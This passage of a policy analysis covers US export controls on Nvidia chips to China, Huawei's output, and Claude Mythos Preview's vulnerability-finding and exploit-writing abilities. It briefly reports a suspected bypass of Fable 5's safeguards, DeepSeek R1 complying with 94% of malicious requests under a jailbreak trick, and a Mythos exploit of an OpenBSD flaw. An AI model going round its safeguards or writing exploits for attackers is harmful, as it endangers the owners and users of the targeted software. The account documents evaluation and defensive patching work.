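The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into its rule on case-by-case review, which covered only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, according to the law-firm digest JD Supra. The H200 fell below that limit, but Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, did not. The conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) were mostly promises by the seller. The seller had to certify that American customers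 could get enough of the same chip, and that making chips for China would not use up factory capacity needed for American orders. China could receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers bought. Sellers also had to check their customers and guard against remote access by others, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

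An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips before export. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the easier review applied only to exports from the United States. Chips sent to China directly from Taiwan still faced a presumption of denial. Besides protecting security, these rules therefore required every licensed chip to enter the United States, where the government could charge a 25% import tariff. Taxing the chips as imports avoided the constitutional problem with taxing exports, at least formally.

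The administration continued to refuse Blackwell sales. Trump had excluded both Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, from the December 2025 announcement, and a bill called the AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban Blackwell-class sales.

### How many H200s arrived

By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. The Financial Times reported that each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, so the licences could have covered about a million chips. But China's economic planning agency had to approve each purchase and approved almost none. In mid-July an American trade official told Congress that very few of the chips had shipped.

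ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries in August, about 10,000 chips each. By November, several large internet companies had received about that number, while around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Regulators had encouraged buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

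Nvidia's accounts give a rough check on these reports. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That would be about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each, the price Reuters reported before sales began. At that price, the Hong Kong stockpile would be worth about $16 billion, so Nvidia probably hadn't yet been paid for most of it.

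On 17 November Colette Kress, who was briefly running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, said the company was no longer shipping US-approved AI chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the end of November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. As of early December, the January rule still allowed H200 sales in principle, but Nvidia wasn't making any.

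### What each chip can do

The table uses the makers' specifications. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR performs up to 2,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, which gives the chip a TPP of 8,000.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sales in China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
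| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | licence needed |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,831 | 141 | 4.8 | licence possible, shipments stopped |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 180 | 8.0 | refused |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 | on sale |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | on sale |

Huawei's newer chip, the 950PR, has a lower score than its older one, which joins two processors in one package. But the 950PR is easier to make and supports the short number formats that recent AI models use. A version with faster memory, the 950DT, was due to enter mass production at the end of 2026.

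The H20 is more capable than its low TPP suggests. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. If those weights take up 40 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 100 times a second (4,000 GB/s ÷ 40 GB), an H200 120 times and Huawei's 950PR 40 times. For a single user, the H20 can therefore generate text almost as fast as the H200 and more than twice as fast as the 950PR. Calculation speed matters more for training or for serving many users at once, and the H200 is much faster at both. Allowing H20 sales mostly helped China run models, while H200 sales also helped it train them.

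### The case for selling

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a large project to another company's chips can take months. Nvidia argues that if Chinese developers can buy its chips, they will keep improving tools and models that run best on American hardware. Otherwise, they will do that work for Huawei, and buyers in other countries may later choose Huawei chips because popular Chinese models run well on them. Huang told the Senate in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. But he also said that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else. In April 2026 he had called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to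 China after Huang's exit* (2026).

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser when the administration made these decisions, put more weight on Huawei. He argued that a total ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and the profits to expand abroad, while selling a second-rate Nvidia chip would take customers from Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, made the official case in a bureau press release, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

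Selling chips it has already built also helps Nvidia pay for the expensive research needed to design new ones.

All of this depends on Chinese companies being free to buy the chips. By the time BIS issued the January rule, Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and had outfoxed the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for running models. This would give Beijing some of the benefit of American chips without the dependence. Chinese developers would get them for the work that Huawei did worst, and Huawei would keep the customers it could serve.

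### How much Huawei can make

Opponents of the sales reply that Chinese factories can't meet demand, so Huawei sells everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. The strength of that reply depends on Huawei's output, and estimates of that output use different methods.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, made the best-known estimate in a December 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations. He estimated that the AI chips Huawei made in 2025 would have 5% of the combined compute of Nvidia's, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Much of the decline comes from Nvidia's growth, so Huawei could double its output and still fall further behind. McGuire multiplied the published performance of each company's chips by estimates of how many it would produce, so his figures depend on Huawei meeting those estimates and on its chips performing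 as advertised. According to TrendForce, he also calculated that the best American chips had about five times the total processing performance of the best Chinese ones, and that the gap would widen to about seventeen times by late 2027.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked at memory instead and was more pessimistic about Huawei. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its compute output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which would make its output 99 times as large. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have about as much HBM as Nvidia but still only a ninth of the compute. The estimate would be too low if Huawei still had a lot of foreign memory in stock, or if Chinese memory makers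 improved faster than Epoch expects.

In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. According to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Huawei expected to make 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to make 500,000 AI chips. But 750,000 950PRs would need 96 million gigabytes of memory, so if Epoch is right about the memory shortage, Huawei may well have missed its target.

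Bernstein Research, an investment research firm, gives the most important contrary forecast. Forkast reports that the firm expects Chinese production capacity to exceed China's total demand for AI chips by 2028. McGuire compared Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, so he and Bernstein could both be right if Chinese demand is only a small fraction of Nvidia's output, or if Cambricon and other Chinese makers grow very quickly. Chinese demand depends on price and on what Beijing lets companies buy.

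Huang has made the strongest public claims about Chinese chipmaking, saying in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind". ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* examines that remark with McGuire. Nvidia has an interest in this view, since a strong Huawei is the main reason to let Nvidia compete in China. If Huawei makes a few per cent of what Nvidia makes and can't fill its orders at home, it has little to sell abroad and is not yet a rival that the United States needs to deprive of sales.

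### When a sale adds to China's total

Let D be the compute Chinese companies want to buy in a year, H what Chinese factories can supply, and N what Nvidia is allowed to sell. If buyers can use either kind of chip, China ends up with

min(D, H + N)

As long as Chinese companies want more chips than Chinese factories and Nvidia together supply, every chip Nvidia sells adds to China's total. Suppose companies want 100 units and Chinese factories can supply 40. Selling them 20 units of Nvidia chips raises the total to 60 and takes no sales from Huawei. If Chinese factories could supply all 100, the same 20 units would replace Chinese chips and add nothing to the total. In effect, Nvidia and Sacks are describing a market where Chinese chips are plentiful, while their opponents are describing one where they are scarce.

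Evidence from 2026 points clearly to a shortage of AI chips in China. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that needs no special permission, listed at over $35 billion in total. Huawei expected its AI-chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders it already had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Some of the companies placing those orders also held licences for the H200.

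If Beijing had released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, it could have added over one and a half times as much compute as Huawei hoped to get from its new chip, the 950PR, all year. Those H200s have a combined TPP of 9.5 billion, compared with 6 billion for Huawei's planned 750,000 950PRs. Even 200,000 H200s, the most The Information expected Beijing to approve, would have added about half as much as Huawei's plan.

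The argument for selling still partly holds during a shortage, because more Nvidia chips would lower prices and Huawei would earn less on each chip it sold. But Huawei most lacks HBM and the capacity to make advanced processors, and more money wouldn't quickly get it either one. Beijing treats chips as a national priority and can also replace some of the lost profit. If Bernstein is right about 2028, selling could then hurt Huawei more and add less to China's total, although Beijing would have even less reason to let Nvidia in.

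The dependence argument has a different weakness, because customers depend on a supplier only if they expect it to keep supplying them. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government blocked the H20, allowed it again and then approved a better chip, the H200, which Nvidia stopped shipping after three months of real deliveries. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that companies that had planned to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. His reasoning is plausible, although state media would say this whatever happened. Huawei has also made its newer chips easier to use with software written for CUDA, as Chan notes, which makes leaving Nvidia less difficult.

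Chan's testimony supports one part of Nvidia's case. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run by pushing developers to work with Huawei and Cambricon. Sales probably could not reverse this now. Beijing rationed the H200 to get Chinese companies used to Chinese chips, even while those companies were desperate for compute.

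### Nvidia's stake and the GAIN AI Act

China used to be one of Nvidia's most important markets. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI-chip market had fallen from 95% to zero, and in 2025 he estimated that the market would soon be worth about $50 billion a year. By late 2026 Nvidia had little need for revenue from China. Its sales of licensed chips there came to $2.4 billion in one quarter, about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for that quarter.

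The claim that sales to China pay for American research is weaker while other customers are waiting for chips. A sale to China then mostly replaces one elsewhere, because both use the same scarce memory and factory capacity. The claim is stronger for chips Nvidia has already made and can't easily sell to anyone else, such as the H20s it wrote off in 2025.

In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill that October. Microsoft supported the Act, which would have helped it as a buyer of scarce chips. Nvidia said that it wasn't holding back chips from American customers and that the Act would restrict competition worldwide.

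Nvidia led the lobbying against the Act with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congressional leaders dropped the Act from the final defence bill in early December 2025, at about the same time as Trump announced the H200 sales. The January rule borrowed the Act's main idea by making sellers certify that American customers had enough supply. Unlike the Act, which would have bound future administrations, the rule left the decision to the Trump administration, which wanted the sales and took a quarter of the proceeds.

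### Security rules in trade talks

Officials openly linked the H20 controls to trade negotiations. In July 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in talks with China in Geneva and London. Lutnick said allowing sales again was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets. Rare earths are a group of metals that American weapons and car factories need, and China dominates their supply.

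Democrats saw this as selling national security. Roll Call reported that during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law rather than leave it to talks that involved technology executives. The White House replied that the Biden administration had let critical technology flow abroad and that Trump's controls were the most rigorous in modern history. The Biden administration had allowed H20 sales but kept the H200 out of China.

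The United States may be safer after trading away an export control if the chip adds little to Chinese military power and the rare earths it gets in return keep American weapons factories running. That case is easier to make for the H20 than for the H200, which is much better for training and which Beijing mostly refused to let in.

The greater harm may come in later negotiations, because a government that gets a control lifted by withholding rare earths has a reason to withhold them again. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Beijing responded the next month by greatly expanding its rare-earth controls, and after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each government suspended its new measure for a year. Washington asks the Dutch and Japanese governments to give up sales of chipmaking machines on security grounds, and they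 could see that the United States was willing to bargain over its own security rules.

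## Claude Mythos Preview and the proposal to secure a 12-to-24-month lead

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them, often with no human help after the first instruction. Armed forces and spy agencies want people who can do this. The advance was much like the sudden leap that Washington fears from China, but an American company had made it.

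### A jump in hacking ability

To break into a computer, an attacker usually finds a flaw in its software, then writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to crash the machine or take it over. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with flaws that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers also ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software, and it took full control of a program in ten cases, which neither of two earlier models had done.

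Mythos Preview could also find subtle flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, OpenBSD keeps a list of the pieces that the other machine has not yet confirmed. It checked where a confirmed range ended but not where it began. An attacker could send a starting point about two billion positions away, which would overflow the arithmetic and make the system treat the same number as both too low and too high. OpenBSD would then delete the only item on its list, try to attach a new item to the deleted one, and crash. Anthropic found this flaw and several dozen others in a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total.

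Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in programming and reasoning. If they are right, a company can produce such a weapon unintentionally, and an outsider looking for signs of a weapons programme would find none.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, found a smaller but still large advance. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, with nobody defending the network. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview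 succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of them about exploits, and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch was less sure about the model's lead in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had given its partners a great deal of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked networking program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Outsiders had mostly known that the technology was coming but were surprised by the date, as they were with China's glider in 2021.

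Anthropic limited access to the model through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, with up to $100 million of free use. Over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and the programme aimed to repair them before someone else had a similar model. Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025, and that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

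A sudden AI advance in code-breaking would also interest spies. If a model found a way to break a widely used form of encryption, an intelligence agency might value that method even more than a software flaw. Replacing encryption takes years, and an agency that kept the method secret could read other people's messages for as long as they kept using the old system. A laboratory that made such a discovery, in China or anywhere else, might well not publish it.

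### Export controls on an American model

In June Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop customers from using it for hacking. On the evening of 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

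Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details, but that officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that turned up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish its order, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account of it.

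The legal basis was also unclear. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, written by lawyers for Just Security, says the Commerce Department probably used its power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department often uses this power for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but the article calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, instead points to a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

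The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on rules for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

Access controls on a model can evidently take effect within hours, while chip controls may take years to slow anyone down. But this access control also cut off every American customer. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. That reaction is awkward for the Trump administration and Anthropic, which both want the rest of the world to depend on American models.

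### The reaction in China

Chinese security experts took Mythos Preview seriously. One analyst quoted by Anthropic compared it to a "fully automatic Gatling gun" facing people who were still sharpening swords. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, called it a "cyber nuclear weapon" in a speech in Beijing on 24 June, while the export controls were in force. He said Project Glasswing had left China out, so Americans could search Chinese software for flaws with a tool that China was not allowed to see. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he wanted a Chinese equivalent to provide "reciprocal strategic deterrence".

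Zhou also announced Tulongfeng, a tool he described as China's version of Mythos. 360 said it had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. Reuters could not verify the figures, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20–30% behind in basic ability. He said 360 made up the difference by combining the models with its own records of past flaws, its security expertise and automated tools.

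The number of flaws is weak evidence of how serious they were or what they cost to find. It also doesn't establish whether Tulongfeng can write exploits, the area where Mythos Preview had improved most. Still, the approach is plausible for finding flaws. Epoch AI notes a startup's claim that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. 360 has obvious reasons to exaggerate, since it sells security products and Zhou sits on China's top political advisory body. Its plan, which resembles Project Glasswing, was to offer its tools first to operators of critical infrastructure and companies that use Chinese technology, according to TMTPost's *周鸿祎：AI对网络安全形成降维打击，360发布“中国版Mythos”* (2026).

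### The case for a long lead

On 14 May, five weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, probably the fullest public argument for restricting Chinese AI. In the scenario it hopes for, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead, so that China matches that year's advances only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are a few months behind, and Beijing makes up for the difference by putting them to use faster. The argument has five premises:

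1. New AI capabilities reach the field in weeks, not years.
2. Compute largely determines who has the best models.
3. AI increasingly helps to develop better AI, so a lead compounds.
4. The right policies can hold a lead of 12 to 24 months.
5. A large lead makes it easier to develop AI safely.

The policies aim to stop chip smuggling and the use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, close gaps in the limits on chipmaking tools, punish and prevent distillation, and promote exports of American AI. All of them would help Anthropic commercially by leaving its Chinese competitors with fewer chips, less opportunity to learn from Claude and fewer foreign customers. The company knows more than most about how frontier models work, and it gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview. But its commercial interest is a reason to discount its confidence wherever readers can't check the evidence.

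### Do capabilities reach the field in weeks?

Anthropic's examples are autonomous targeting, drone swarms and the discovery of software flaws. The last fits the premise well, because a hacking team needs only a computer and someone to choose the targets. Project Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview within weeks, and Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

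Swarms and targeting are different, because armed forces have to fit new software into weapons, train people and test the result. Anthropic writes that the PLA has already deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate uncrewed vehicles, but public tenders and patents mostly show interest and research.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the premise. He has studied how more than ten technologies with many uses, such as electricity, spread through economies and armies. Electrification changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years to affect national power, the benefits of chip controls shrink and their long-term drawbacks, including pushing China to make its own chips, matter more.

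One reader replied that Ding had not taken seriously how fast AI might improve. Ding does discuss the possibility, but argues that organisations would still need time to adjust. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write an entire product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up its output.

### Does a lead compound?

The shortages that Chinese developers report support the premise about compute, although DeepSeek showed that better methods can partly make up for a lack of it. Mythos Preview is also consistent with the premise, since its hacking ability came from the kind of general progress that compute helps produce. Anthropic's more distinctive claim is that AI now helps build its successors, so whoever is ahead pulls further ahead.

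The best evidence on this came in November from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent a further speed-up, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

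Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason is that the information could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it did not simply accept the company's view. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of that report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

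A speed-up at one American company lengthens the American lead only if Chinese developers don't speed up by a similar amount. Suppose the best Chinese models are eight months behind, roughly what CAISI found for DeepSeek V4, and American progress runs at twice its old pace for a year. The table shows the outcome for four Chinese paces. The last column assumes Chinese developers keep the pace they reached by the end of that year.

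| Chinese pace during the year | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Months until China reaches the American level of that date |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 20 | 20 |
| 1.5 times the old pace | 14 | 9 |
| Twice the old pace | 8 | 4 |
| Doubles after 8 months, when Chinese models reach today's American level | 16 | 8 |

China ends up 12 to 24 months behind only if its development doesn't speed up. If both countries speed up equally, the lag falls by half, because Chinese developers make the same progress in half the time.

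The bottom row is perhaps the most natural reading of "AI helps to build AI". If a developer's pace depends only on how good its own models are, the follower goes through the same stages eight months later. The gap in ability grows from eight months of progress at the old pace to sixteen, but the delay stays at eight months. The wider gap could be decisive in a war that year, but it gives no extra time to prepare for the day China gets the same model.

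The delay grows only if the leader has some further advantage. Compute is an obvious candidate, since AI research assistants need the same scarce chips as other AI work, and Chinese companies already ration those chips. Published research, theft and distillation tend to shorten the delay. No assessment like METR's exists for any Chinese developer, so nobody outside those companies can say with confidence which row is closest.

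### Can policy hold a lead of 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but its compute figures allow a rough check. It cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. By the formula for DeepSeek, a developer with an eleventh of its rival's chips reaches the same level about 21 months later if methods improve fourfold a year. That is within Anthropic's range. But if AI assistance doubled the pace of research in both countries, methods would improve sixteenfold a year and the delay would drop to about 10 months. Faster research therefore makes the lead harder to secure unless the United States can prevent China from getting the same speed-up.

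The American lead has also so far been shorter than the proposed 12 to 24 months. Zhipu's open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks after five months. Anthropic would reply that Chinese companies could still smuggle chips, rent them abroad and copy American models during that time, and that its proposals would close those routes. They might, but no government has closed them yet, so a 12-to-24-month lead remains a forecast.

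None of the three policy areas addresses the theft of a model's weights. A spy who copied the weights could eliminate a two-year lead in a day, and a longer lead would give spies more reason to steal them.

### Does a lead make AI safer?

Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will rush their testing and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It also points to weaker safety practices in China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

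Those figures are a reason to worry about who has powerful models, but they don't show that American companies would be more careful with a longer lead. Mythos Preview is better evidence that they would, because Anthropic used its head start to get software repaired. But the model's nearest rival was also American, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which took over AISI's network as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A 20-month lead over China would not have given Anthropic a 20-month head start, because it would still have had to worry about OpenAI.

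Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer. He cites a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which teams can move faster by neglecting safety. When each team knows only its own strength, adding more teams makes disaster more likely if skill matters little, but less likely if it matters a lot. The model is far too simple to settle what the United States should do, but it shows that having fewer serious competitors isn't always safer.

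Critics also object that trying to secure a lead is itself racing. Each step to get ahead, such as building more data centres or delaying regulation, gives the other side a reason to do the same. The reply is that China was pursuing leadership in AI long before Anthropic wrote its paper, so American restraint might only change who wins. A lead would give Washington the option of slowing down, which it would lack if Chinese companies were only weeks behind. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. That would take an agreement among American companies or a law binding them all, and a lead over China would not automatically produce either.

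### Sabotage and the security dilemma

In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state arms in response, and both may end up worse off. Zhou's speech closely fits this pattern. Anthropic presented Project Glasswing as a defensive programme, but Zhou saw a weapon in American hands and concluded that China needed one too.

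Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took this logic further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state that alone had AI far better than humans in nearly every field might be able to disarm its rivals, and that a state that lost control of such AI might endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to intervene early. They could start by spying and secretly sabotaging a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bombing data centres. The paper called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and presented it as a reason not to seek a monopoly.

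A simple inequality shows what drives the danger. Sabotage looks worthwhile to a rival when

q × w × M > X

where q is the chance that the leader's advantage will become decisive, w is the chance that sabotage would prevent this, M is the rival's loss if it happens, and X is the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. If M is 100, w is 50% and X is 4, in any unit, sabotage pays once q rises above 8%. A policy of securing the largest possible lead raises q, or at least Beijing's estimate of it. A public promise that the lead will keep growing does so too.

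Anthropic answers that an overwhelming American advantage would itself deter aggression. In the inequality, better defences would lower w and the threat of retaliation would raise X. This could well be true once the United States has the advantage, but it's less reassuring about the period before, when a rival may think it has to act now or never. The sabotage argument also has weak points. Beijing would have to recognise a decisive project in time, and even METR, with access to private data, could only say that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Bombing a data centre would also risk war between nuclear powers, so a rival would probably prefer to steal the model.

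*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments track AI chips and keep them away from terrorists and rogue states, much as they do with nuclear material. It objects to a bid for dominance, not to chip controls as such. A control that delays a Chinese capability by six months is much less threatening than a programme to keep the US permanently out of China's reach, even if BIS writes the same rule for both.

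### Adoption

Some opponents think the frontier is the wrong thing to compete over, because a country gains power mainly by using a technology widely. Anthropic partly agrees and lists domestic adoption as one of four areas of competition. It fears that China could adopt slightly weaker models faster and come out ahead.

Ding expects the opposite. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies such as Alibaba. In forthcoming research, he finds that China also trails the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its civilian and military sectors. If he is right, a Chinese model as good as the best American one would not give China equal power, and Washington could tolerate a smaller lead.

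This argument is good for economic growth and most military uses, but weaker for cyberattacks, where a small team can do great damage with a model that the rest of the country hardly uses. Ding doubts that AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders, but he concedes that if Mythos had been Chinese, Beijing might have got early access to it. Chinese rules require some companies to report software flaws to the government, although it's unclear which companies they cover.

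### Beijing's view and the safety talks

Beijing says all countries have a right to develop AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against AI becoming the preserve of a few countries and companies. The position is partly self-interested, as the United States and its allies control most of the technology that China wants. Beijing also restricts exports itself, including those of rare earths.

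Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety. One proposed way to verify an AI agreement is to build chips whose past use can be checked. China might conceivably accept that method if it ran its AI on American chips. If it had learned to do without them, it would have to build the same feature into its own chips, and American inspectors would have to trust it. Beijing has already accused Nvidia of selling chips with security flaws, so trust would be a problem either way.

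The controls came up when American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Two months later Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

Yet the two governments reached agreements while the controls were in force. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel and the "minimum guardrails" followed in the autumn of 2026. The controls may still limit what talks can achieve, since none of these agreements required either side to give up a capability it wanted.

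Anthropic thinks Washington would get better terms from a position of strength. Beijing might offer more to a rival it couldn't catch, especially if it got chips in return. But a government that expects to be permanently behind has little reason to accept limits that would keep it there, and the country ahead has little reason to limit itself. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and built its own within three years. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

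## Kimi K3 and the measurement of China's lag

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model, and sends each token to 16 of its 896 small expert networks. Few people expected so much from Moonshot. In late 2025 CAISI had found an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to be only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that a week before K3 came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier".

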